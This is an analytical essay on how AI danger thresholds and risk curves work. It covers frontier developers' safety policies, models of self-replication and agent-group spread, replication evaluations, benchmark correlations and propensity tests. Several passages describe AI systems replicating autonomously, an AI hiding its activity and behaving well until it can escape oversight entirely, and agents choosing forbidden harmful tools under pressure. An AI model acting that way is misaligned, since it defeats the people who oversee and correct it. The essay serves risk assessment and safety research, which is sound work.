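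Nine months later the question was still open. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

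Adding safeguards whenever the evidence was unclear solved Anthropic's immediate problem. But the company's larger aim was for a threshold crossing to be a public event that persuaded other companies and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for acting.

Anthropic's new policy replaces fixed lists of future safeguards with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument, at each threshold, that their systems will not cause catastrophic harm. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument has to show that using the product or stealing the model would not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misaligned systems, the argument can start out simple and rest on what the model is unable to do. As models improve, it will probably also need evidence about how they tend to behave and about the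 monitoring and restrictions around them.

Anthropic (2025) had already tried the format in a pilot report, reviewed by METR, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a future goal.

An argued case can include evidence that doesn't fit a list of safeguards, and nobody has to know years ahead which safeguards will work. But the thresholds still determine when an argument is due, so it is still hard to establish that one has been crossed. People can now also dispute whether the argument is good. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers.

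Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund say that, for now, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, makes much the same criticism of Google.

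Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite besides the ambiguity: a political climate hostile to regulation, and later safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The strong arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them all if its competitors do not. It also dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although they came to view the update more favourably because of the new reporting requirements. Someone could accept everything Anthropic says about ambiguous evidence and still think it should have kept the commitment to pause.

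### Whether a blurred boundary is still a boundary

If the experts who built a model can't tell after nine months whether it has crossed a danger threshold, one might reasonably wonder whether the threshold exists. No single improvement seems to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. A developer could say this about every improvement and never conclude that a model has crossed the threshold.

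The same reasoning would show that nobody is tall, since one extra millimetre never makes a short person tall. A boundary can have clear cases on both sides even when the cases in between are uncertain. GPT-2, whose text often became incoherent within a page, was clearly below Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. A system that could guide a chemistry graduate through every step of making a nerve agent, and spot mistakes from photographs, would clearly be above it.

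Some of that doubt comes from the word "significantly" and some from poor evidence about what the models can do. Better experiments would improve the evidence, but they wouldn't settle what counts as "significantly", so someone has to choose a cutoff. Speed limits work this way. No particular speed marks the start of dangerous driving, yet a limit of 50 kilometres an hour is enforceable, and few people think it meaningless just because 51 is almost as safe.

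AI policies can likewise set a precise trigger within an imprecise range. Anterola and colleagues propose a cutoff for simulated network attacks that is precise enough for two evaluators to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level to signal that a model may reach that level in the foreseeable future, although a forecast is harder to check than a test result.

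Another solution is to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it tightened security at once. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until September 1. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar effect, because it required a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. An ambiguous result leads to safeguards if the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, but to no action if critics have to show that it is above.

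## How a smooth rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in danger

A developer can put a trigger anywhere on the scale, but whether risk rises steeply near it depends on how the harm would come about. In the invented attack, the chance of success rose from 5% to 95% over six index points only because of the formula used. At least five mechanisms could make a real risk curve steep while the underlying ability rises smoothly, but all of them depend on conditions that may not hold.

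### Contests

The outcome of a contest depends on how much better one side is than the other. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player's expected score follows from the rating gap Δ:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−Δ/400</sup>)

A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent can expect to score 9% in a long match, an equal player 50%, and a player rated 400 points above 91%. Another 400 points would bring the score to 99%. The same 400-point gain therefore raises the expected score by 41 percentage points when the players start out equal, but by only 8 when the player is already 400 points ahead.

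The LessWrong post built around the question "can it outwit us?" relies on this curve. Its main example is an AI that gains one IQ point a day. No single day's gain is remarkable, but within a fairly short period the AI goes from sometimes outwitting people to doing so reliably. Another example, from the researcher Andy Jones, is chess. Chess engines gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. According to the post, programming followed the same pattern in 2025, when Claude models went from somewhat useful to transforming the work in nine months of incremental releases. Persuasion, virus design and AI research could follow, since all seem to depend on general intelligence and none seems to need skill far beyond that of the best humans.

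The chess figures are slightly inconsistent. At 50 points a year, going from 90% to 10% would take about 15 years, because it requires a swing of about 760 points. Ten years would take the grandmaster only from about 81% to 19%. The logistic curve means that a contest has a steep part, but AI may not pass through it quickly. The speed also depends on how much luck is involved, because a player needs a larger advantage in skill to win reliably in a game with more chance. Outwitting humanity also isn't one game with one rating. People can cooperate, change the rules or cut the power, and an AI could be far ahead of them at programming but still bad at running a factory.

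An attacker can also become dangerous well before the two sides are equal. If an attacker gets *m* independent attempts and needs only one success, the chance of succeeding is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. An attacker 400 points behind has a 9% chance on each attempt and an 85% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

### Long chains of steps

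Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

success = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

On a task that requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% it succeeds in 82%. Someone who looked only at accuracy on individual steps would see a slight improvement in a model that was already good.

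*Why science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the same arithmetic to argue that sudden jumps are partly an illusion. If a model gradually gets better at each digit of a ten-digit answer, the chance of getting all ten right seems to jump, while the number of correct digits rises gradually. This is a good reason to expect that evaluators who score the steps separately can see such jumps coming. It is less reassuring about harm, which often depends on getting the whole answer right, as when a thief needs all ten digits of a code to open a safe.

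Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports a test in which an AI agent built to spread between computers succeeded at the three stages about 80%, 53% and 88% of the time. Multiplied together, these rates give about 37% for a complete attempt. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the last stage. If the middle rate rose to 88%, the success rate for a complete attempt would rise to about 62%.

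The formula gives the wrong answer when failures cluster on certain targets. Suppose every step succeeds on half of all targets, which are easy, and each step succeeds 90% of the time on the other half. The average step succeeds 95% of the time, but the model finishes 56% of its attempts instead of the 36% given by the formula. The success rate would also have started rising earlier and risen more gradually, because the model would have succeeded on the easy targets first.

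A model that notices its mistakes can also try again. One retry per step raises the success rate for each step from 90% to 99%, which raises the success rate for a whole 20-step task from 12% to 82%. A model could therefore become much more dangerous by learning to check its work, even if its first attempts at each step don't improve.

### A missing part

Some harms need several different abilities at once. If the abilities have success rates *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, and a plan needs all of them, then

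joint success = *a*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sub>2</sub> × … × *a*<sub>*k*</sub>

A general index behaves more like the average of these rates. A model with four abilities at 0.9 and a fifth at 0.05 has an average of 0.73 and a joint success rate of 3%. Raising the fifth ability to 0.9 increases the average moderately, to 0.90, but increases joint success to 59%. Making the four strong abilities perfect instead would increase the average to 0.81 and joint success to only 5%.

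Loss of control over an AI system may be a harm of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that it would require systems to combine several abilities, in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, and that the systems of the time could not do this. In the replication tests it gives as an example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly at other tasks. Those models are old now, but this mix of strong and weak abilities makes the mechanism possible.

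According to the LessWrong post, a lagging ability doesn't necessarily give people time to study the others safely, because the others keep improving in the meantime. If the four strong abilities reached 0.99 first, joint success would rise from 5% to 86% when the fifth caught up, a larger step than before. Developers may also not know which ability is missing, in which case they won't be watching for it.

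Danger rises suddenly in this way only if no person or other program can do the job the model can't. If the model does four jobs with a success rate of 0.9 each, and a human accomplice or another program can do the fifth at 0.6, joint success is already 39%. A model that learns to do the fifth job at 0.9 adds only 20 percentage points. The effect is therefore weaker for misuse, where people can fill the gaps, than for a system acting alone. It also disappears if a model's abilities all rise together, although the product of several rising rates is still steeper than their average.

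### The number of capable actors

AI can also increase danger by letting more people do something that a few experts could already do. Suppose the relevant skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in a population of *M* people. The number who can manage a task that requires skill *z* standard deviations above the mean is

capable people = *M* × (1 − Φ(*z*))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of people below that level. About 3 people in 100,000 are more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, and about 135 in 100,000 are more than 3 above it. If help from AI lowers the requirement from 4 to 3, about 43 times as many people qualify.

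Very few of them would want to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the population is a billion and one person in a million is willing, regardless of skill. With the requirement at 4, the expected number of people who are both able and willing is 0.03, so the chance that at least one exists is about 3%. With the requirement at 3, the expected number is 1.35 and the chance is about 74%. A general index would show only the improvement in the AI behind this increase.

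The factor of 43 follows from assuming a bell curve and is not based on observed events. Nobody has measured the skills needed for catastrophic harm precisely enough to know the shape of the distribution that far from the average. If the number of people above a given skill level fell only tenfold with each standard deviation, lowering the requirement by one standard deviation would produce a tenfold increase in capable people. The increase in danger would be smaller still if most of the newly capable people lacked money, equipment or materials, or if AI mainly helped people who were already experts. There is some evidence that AI helps beginners. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models were making risky laboratory work accessible to people without experience.

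### Self-sustaining spread

The remaining mechanism has a real boundary in it. Suppose an autonomous system can set up further copies of itself, and each running copy leads to *R* others on average before it stops. If *N*<sub>0</sub> copies start the process, the expected number in generation *k* is

*N*<sub>*k*</sub> = *N*<sub>0</sub> × *R*<sup>*k*</sup>

If the process starts with 100 copies and an *R* of 0.9, it dies out after about 1,000 copies in all. With an *R* of 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone has nearly 12,000 copies. A small improvement in ability that raises *R* from just below 1 to just above it changes the outcome from extinction to self-sustaining growth.

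Growth isn't certain even above the boundary. If the number of new copies each copy makes varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (with a Poisson distribution), the line descended from a single copy dies out about 82% of the time. Growth can also be slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to become dangerous abruptly, has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. The comparison is fair for the eventual outcome, but the speed of growth depends on how long a generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, a process doubles in less than a second if each generation lasts a millisecond, but takes nearly two years if each lasts a day.

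The number of copies can matter as much as the ability of each. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of AI agents that tries to gain computing resources and add members, while some members run out of resources or defenders shut them down. Let *κ* be the number of agents added per existing agent after a successful attempt, and *μ* the fraction lost during each attempt. The group grows if its chance of success is greater than *μ*/*κ*. When the agents work separately, the size of the group makes no difference to this condition. When they share discoveries, the chance of success rises with the size of the group *N*:

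*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>ref</sub>) × (*N*/*N*<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−*β*</sup>

Here *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the chance of success for a tested group of size *N*<sub>ref</sub>, and *β* measures how much collaboration helps. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, a group needs a 20% success rate to grow, and *β* is 0.035. Doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of its failures. Even so, a group of more than about 463 would grow, with the same model that looked harmless in the test with 16. If a better model raised the success rate of 16 agents to 15%, the critical size would fall to about 90.

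These numbers are very sensitive to *β*. Halving it raises the critical size from 463 to about 13,400. The model also assumes that resources don't run short and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. In the same example, a group of 10,000 succeeds only 28% of the time, so a loss rate about 40% higher would stop it growing. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and don't establish whether any current system is near such a threshold. They point out a worrying gap in the evidence, which is that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only cover groups of up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the size of agent groups gradually and measure how their abilities change.

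### Tests of autonomous replication

Evaluators mostly test the abilities a system would need to replicate, such as obtaining computing power, instead of letting it spread. AISI's RepliBench is a set of such tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI found these improvements only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer reports that AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. AISI had no evidence that models tried to replicate without being asked.

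Success on the parts of a task is weak evidence of success on the whole, because a long chain can fail at any step and one missing part can block the entire task. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted, so the reviewers called the evidence "Speculative". The review covers only models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also note that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. A replication test realistic enough to settle the question might set off actual autonomous replication.

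The newest experiments are closer to complete replication. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report tests at Anthropic of models small enough to run on cheap consumer devices. These models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed a simplified version of the process from beginning to end, but the tests left out some security steps, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match the stronger ones by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

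They expect such a system to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off. If 100 copies doubled every three days, they would reach a million after about 40 days. Defenders would have time to notice, but probably not enough to develop a response from scratch.

### Whether weaker versions give warning

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI is more likely to transform the world through continuous acceleration than through a sudden breakthrough. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will have a slightly less capable one, and it will already have enormous economic and military effects. When an AI that could give its owner a decisive military advantage arrived,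 rivals would already have something nearly as good, and people would have had a chance to react to the weaker versions.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" would still be fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his definition, under which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

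AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a related reason to expect continuous progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. If adding hardware produced outsized gains, developers would probably have done so already, rather than just before AGI. The usual counterexample is human evolution, in which seemingly modest changes to the brain gave our ancestors abilities that chimpanzees lack. AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to stumble on a large gain in usefulness.

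I think the first half of Christiano's argument is stronger than the second.

A slightly less capable version of an AI system almost always comes first, but it may do much less harm. On a 20-step task, raising reliability at each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 82%.

The weaker version gives a useful warning only if someone uses it. A criminal who can easily make 1,000 attempts will use a system that succeeds 12% of the time, so harm will appear early and grow gradually. Someone who gets one attempt, and will go to prison if it fails, may wait for the better system. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI that wants to escape oversight. If it can conceal only 95% of what it is doing, it has a reason to behave well until it can conceal everything, so the weaker version produces no small disaster for people to learn from.

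People may also react badly to the warnings they do get. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attitudes will probably shift once AI is clearly better than humans in many fields, but not necessarily towards caution. People might instead hand their decisions over to the AI. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent tends to assume that an apparent blunder is a trap, and people might similarly stop trusting their own judgement when an AI seems to make a mistake.

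Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for near-term predictions on which they disagreed. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano initially put the chance below 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It) reports that AI reached that standard in July 2025. The result counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but it is a single event about the pace of progress in mathematics, not about how steeply harm rises with ability.

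### What flattens the curve

Risk rises more gradually when targets vary in difficulty. Suppose the invented attack had many targets instead of one, with difficulties spread evenly from 150 to 180 on the index. The share of targets that an attacker can break into would rise from 5% to 95% over about 27 points, which would take nearly two years instead of five months. The risk to each individual target would still rise suddenly. Variety helps less if many targets use the same software and so share the same weakness. It doesn't help at all if the attacker needs only one target and can choose the easiest.

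Partial safeguards lower the risk curve. If a filter stops 90% of harmful attempts at every level of capability, a rise in risk from 5% to 95% becomes a rise from 0.5% to 9.5%, which is a tenth as large but just as steep in proportion. Real filters are less dependable. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, even though safeguards had improved. Risk can also jump if models or attackers suddenly learn to get around a safeguard.

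A safeguard that stops only some new copies can still end self-sustaining spread. If each copy makes an average of 1.6 new ones (*R* = 1.6), stopping half of them lowers *R* to 0.8, and the population dies out. In general, defenders have to stop more than a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of new copies, just as a vaccination campaign can end an epidemic without reaching everyone. When *R* is just below 1, even a slight weakening of defences can be dangerous because it can push *R* above 1 and allow the population to grow.

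Defenders can also improve. Only the rating gap matters in a contest, so if attackers gain 50 Elo points a year and defenders gain 40, the gap changes by 10 points a year. Attackers would then take 40 years instead of 8 to go from 200 points behind to 200 ahead. Better defences shift the whole risk curve to the right while AI moves along it. If defenders use the same models as attackers but always adopt them six months later, steady progress of 14 index points a year keeps them seven points behind. They fall further behind only if progress accelerates or their delay grows.

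### Steepness in capability and steepness in time

A success rate can rise steeply with capability but still rise gradually over time, because the time the rise takes is the capability gain it requires divided by the pace of progress. The table compares how long it would take to go from a 10% to a 90% success rate in several of the cases above.

| Case | Change needed | Assumed pace | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
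| The invented attack | 4.4 index points | 14 points a year | 4 months |
| A task as steep as ARC-AGI | 21 index points | 14 points a year | 18 months |
| A 20-step task | Failure rate per step falls from 11% to 0.5% | Halves every 4.3 months | 19 months |
| A task as steep as WeirdML | 55 index points | 14 points a year | 4 years |
| Chess against a fixed opponent | 763 Elo points | 50 points a year | 15 years |

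The pace for the 20-step task assumes that the failure rate per step halves whenever METR's time horizon doubles, which happens about every 4.3 months at 14 ECI points a year. On that assumption, success on a longer task starts rising later but no more suddenly. Going from 10% to 90% success takes about 4.4 halvings whether the task has 20 steps or 200. The rise looks much more gradual on a graph of time than on a graph of reliability per step, where it is very steep.

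All these times would be shorter if AI progress sped up, for example because AI systems accelerated AI research. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, a forum post, uses time horizons to estimate how much faster progress would have to be for dangerous AI to arrive within six months. It assumes that dangerous AI would need a time horizon about 1,000 times longer than models had when the post appeared. That is ten doublings, which would take five years at the post's rate of one every six months, so progress would have to be ten times as fast. At the more recent rate of one doubling every 4.3 months, ten doublings would take about three and a half years, or about four months with a tenfold acceleration. These estimates depend on the assumed thousandfold increase, and mechanisms such as repeated attempts or help from human accomplices could make AI dangerous long before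 it reached that point.

### Steps between releases

How large a step observers see depends on how often new models come out. If the index rises by *g* points a year and a new model comes out every *T* years, the risk changes from one release to the next by

*R*(*c* + *gT*) − *R*(*c*)

where *R*(*c*) is again the risk at capability *c*. With monthly releases, successive models would succeed at the invented attack about 3%, 9%, 24%, 50%, 76%, 91% and 97% of the time. Observers would have several months in which the danger was obvious but not yet at its height. With releases six months apart, they might see one model at 3% and the next at 97%. Nothing about the underlying progress would be different.

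Real releases can be far enough apart for this to matter. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two consecutive record-holders, are eight points apart. If the steep part of a curve like the invented one lay in the middle of that gap, the success rate would have gone from about 2% to 98% between the two models. On a task with a curve as shallow as WeirdML's, the same eight points would change the success rate by at most about 16 percentage points.

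A sudden jump in what models can do doesn't have to cause a sudden jump in harm, because attackers need time to learn what a new model is good for, and some will keep using older tools. Delaying a release gives defenders more time to prepare, but if development continues during the delay, the released model will be further ahead of the last one. Developers can see more of the gradual rise in ability than the public can, because they can test intermediate versions saved during training, but they may miss it if they test only the finished model.

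## Whether general scores track dangerous capabilities

A risk curve plots risk against a measure of capability. For an attack on a computer network, the natural measure is hacking skill. A general index can replace it only if models with higher scores are also better at hacking, and if the relationship is close enough to show roughly where the danger begins.

### Correlations among ordinary benchmarks

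Most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 17 of them in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in coding.

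The correlations for individual pairs of tests are much less certain than the medians, because some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98. The ECI's correlations with the tests ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but they are high partly because those tests are inputs to the index.

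Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns in test scores beyond the main one. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next-best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component gave every test a positive weight and captured about half the variation. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

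The post describes two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want them all and developers pay to improve them all. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models, which beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training on ordinary web text, fit the deep one. The post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

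The difference matters a lot for dangerous capabilities. Few customers want help with pathogens, so in a contingent world a model's ability to give that help could lag far behind the index, or pull ahead if someone trained for it. In a deep world, that ability would rise with the model's other capabilities, even if no one wanted it to.

### The effect of release dates

Models released years apart differ in almost every way, which can make two unrelated abilities look closely related. The table shows twelve invented models, four from each of three years. Each pair of numbers gives a model's general score, then its hacking score.

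| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 134, 134 | 134, 126 | 126, 134 | 126, 126 |
| 2025 | 148, 148 | 148, 140 | 140, 148 | 140, 140 |
| 2026 | 162, 162 | 162, 154 | 154, 162 | 154, 154 |

Within any one year, the general score doesn't help predict the hacking score. Half of the models with the higher general score are good at hacking for their year, and so are half of those with the lower one, so the correlation is exactly zero. Across all twelve models it is 0.89, because both scores rise by 14 points a year. If the correlation within each year were 0.3, the overall figure would rise only to 0.92, so a high overall correlation is weak evidence of how the scores are related among models of the same date. Dropping the 2026 models would lower the overall correlation from 0.89 to 0.75 without any change in how the abilities are related.

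Real comparisons have the same problem. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which almost any test would rank in much the same order. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built its own capability measure and found a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models. But the measure also had a correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models, so its agreement with the ECI is weaker confirmation than it appears. The paper acknowledges that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks".

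Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of release dates from benchmark scores. The study used 96 configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks of one leaderboard. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu estimated how much of each score the release date could predict, subtracted it, and analysed the remainder. The main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Even after the adjustment, only one factor stood out from random noise, so general ability doesn't seem to be just an effect of release date. Zhu also cites a study by Ryan Kearns in which adjusting for model size instead of date lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

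*ReLE* (2026), a study of Chinese models, found a much lower average correlation of about 0.26 between areas such as language and reasoning. Some of the disagreement may come from formatting. Capable general-purpose models lost marks on tool use because they gave wordy answers or didn't call tools in the required format, so their low scores don't necessarily mean they lacked the ability.

A model with a higher index score can even be worse at a particular task. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes forecasting problems on which models with higher ECI scores did worse. Models from different companies also differ in their training and safety work, so comparing them can't show that capability was responsible. The researchers therefore repeated the test among ten OpenAI models and found the same pattern.

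Adjusting for date isn't always appropriate, because it removes the real improvement in newer models. Forecasters can use the trend over time to predict whether next year's models will be better at hacking, as long as developers keep improving both general ability and hacking ability. But that trend doesn't help a developer decide which of this month's models needs extra safeguards, so the developer has to rely on the weaker correlation among models of the same date.

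### Tests of hazardous knowledge and skill

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of their results on twelve ordinary tests, which explained about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. One benchmark, WMDP, asks questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, and counts a model as safer if it gets more answers wrong. Its correlation with capability was strongly negative, meaning that more capable models generally had more hazardous knowledge.

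That described the models of the time reasonably well. But they ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models available, and a wide range of sizes inflates correlations just as a wide range of dates does. The models had also mostly learned from whatever text their developers could collect, and a developer who removes hazardous material from that text can break the link between general scores and dangerous capabilities.

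The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an "unlearning" method that lowered WMDP scores while largely preserving general ability, but warns that a lower score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dual-use biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and presents this as a safeguard that is hard to undo. Some developers now filter the training data for their products too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding attack code, malware and instructions for using them from the training data, and rates the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own as "competent but clearly bounded".

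In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on ordinary games but gave them no feedback on predicting replies to check. A model with 64 million parameters still learned much of the skill. In positions with at least two legal replies, the legal reply it rated most likely was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance. But it also gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, so it would have done badly on a simple test of whether it could play legal chess.

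As the models improved at the rest of chess, the gap between those trained with and without the feedback grew, but the missing skill also took less data to restore. Once Marosi and Antal turned the feedback back on, the most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the data a new model would have needed, or 3% to 7.5% including the steps needed to restart training. An artificial rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so most of the advantage came from what the models had already learned about chess. Marosi and Antal found the same pattern when they filtered the programming language Rust out of the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model.

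If hazardous skills behave like this, then a filtered model's low score on a hazard test can be accurate but misleading. Someone with the model's weights and the right data could restore the skill, and the better the model was in general, the less data they would need. A general index might then be a better guide than the hazard test to what a determined attacker could soon achieve. But this is quite speculative, because good records of failed virology experiments are not free and plentiful like chess games.

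Hacking is the clearest case of a dangerous ability rising without anyone aiming for it. Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the model still improved substantially on them. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes this improvement to general gains. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the company said Opus 5 came close to Claude Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that the gap appeared on Anthropic's own test, where models must find flaws and then attack them with little human guidance.

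The general scores did not reflect this gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives an ECI of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, the general-use model Anthropic launched alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic also judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. An index that scored Opus 5 and Mythos 5 almost equally would therefore have been about right for research and for finding flaws, but wrong for turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic has also deliberately tried to widen such gaps. Its *Claude Opus 4.7* describes experiments during training to reduce that model's hacking ability while its other abilities improved.

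Some general tests also track dangerous capabilities better than others. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a judge's comparisons of model transcripts to predict the models' abilities. Predictions of hacking ability had 4.4 times as much error when based on mathematics transcripts as when based on hacking transcripts, and 3.6 times as much when based on science transcripts. Agentic transcripts, however, predicted mathematics and science ability about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. The ECI leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so it may be a poor choice for tracking cyber risk. The Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, should be better.

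Biology is harder to assess. CSIS expects most dangerous capabilities to emerge less evenly than hacking, which takes place entirely online and benefits from training that favours easily checked skills such as coding. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack program works, but it may take weeks to find out that a cell culture has failed. WMDP tests only written knowledge, and trials of practical uplift usually involve one or a few models, too few to calculate a useful correlation with an index.

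For autonomy, most of the evidence concerns ordinary work rather than replication or escape. Zhu's leaderboard included four tests of paid or multi-step work, and a simple average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in them. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with some prediction methods. METR's time horizons also correlate strongly with other benchmarks, but Epoch AI thinks the long span of dates explains some of this, and notes that current models do differ on them. General scores probably track autonomy at office work fairly well, but there is much less reason to trust them as a measure of how well a system could obtain computing power while people try to stop it.

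### Capability and propensity

A general index could track every dangerous capability perfectly without predicting whether a model will use those capabilities. To measure this propensity separately, researchers have to design tests whose results don't depend on the model's skill.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents choose harmful tools under pressure, using 5,874 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. In each scenario, the agent has a task and two tools that are supposed to complete it, one safe and the other harmful and explicitly forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error, which the agent learns is not its fault, while up to twelve messages put it under growing pressure to finish. Any model that can use tools could choose the harmful one, so the choice reflects propensity rather than ability.

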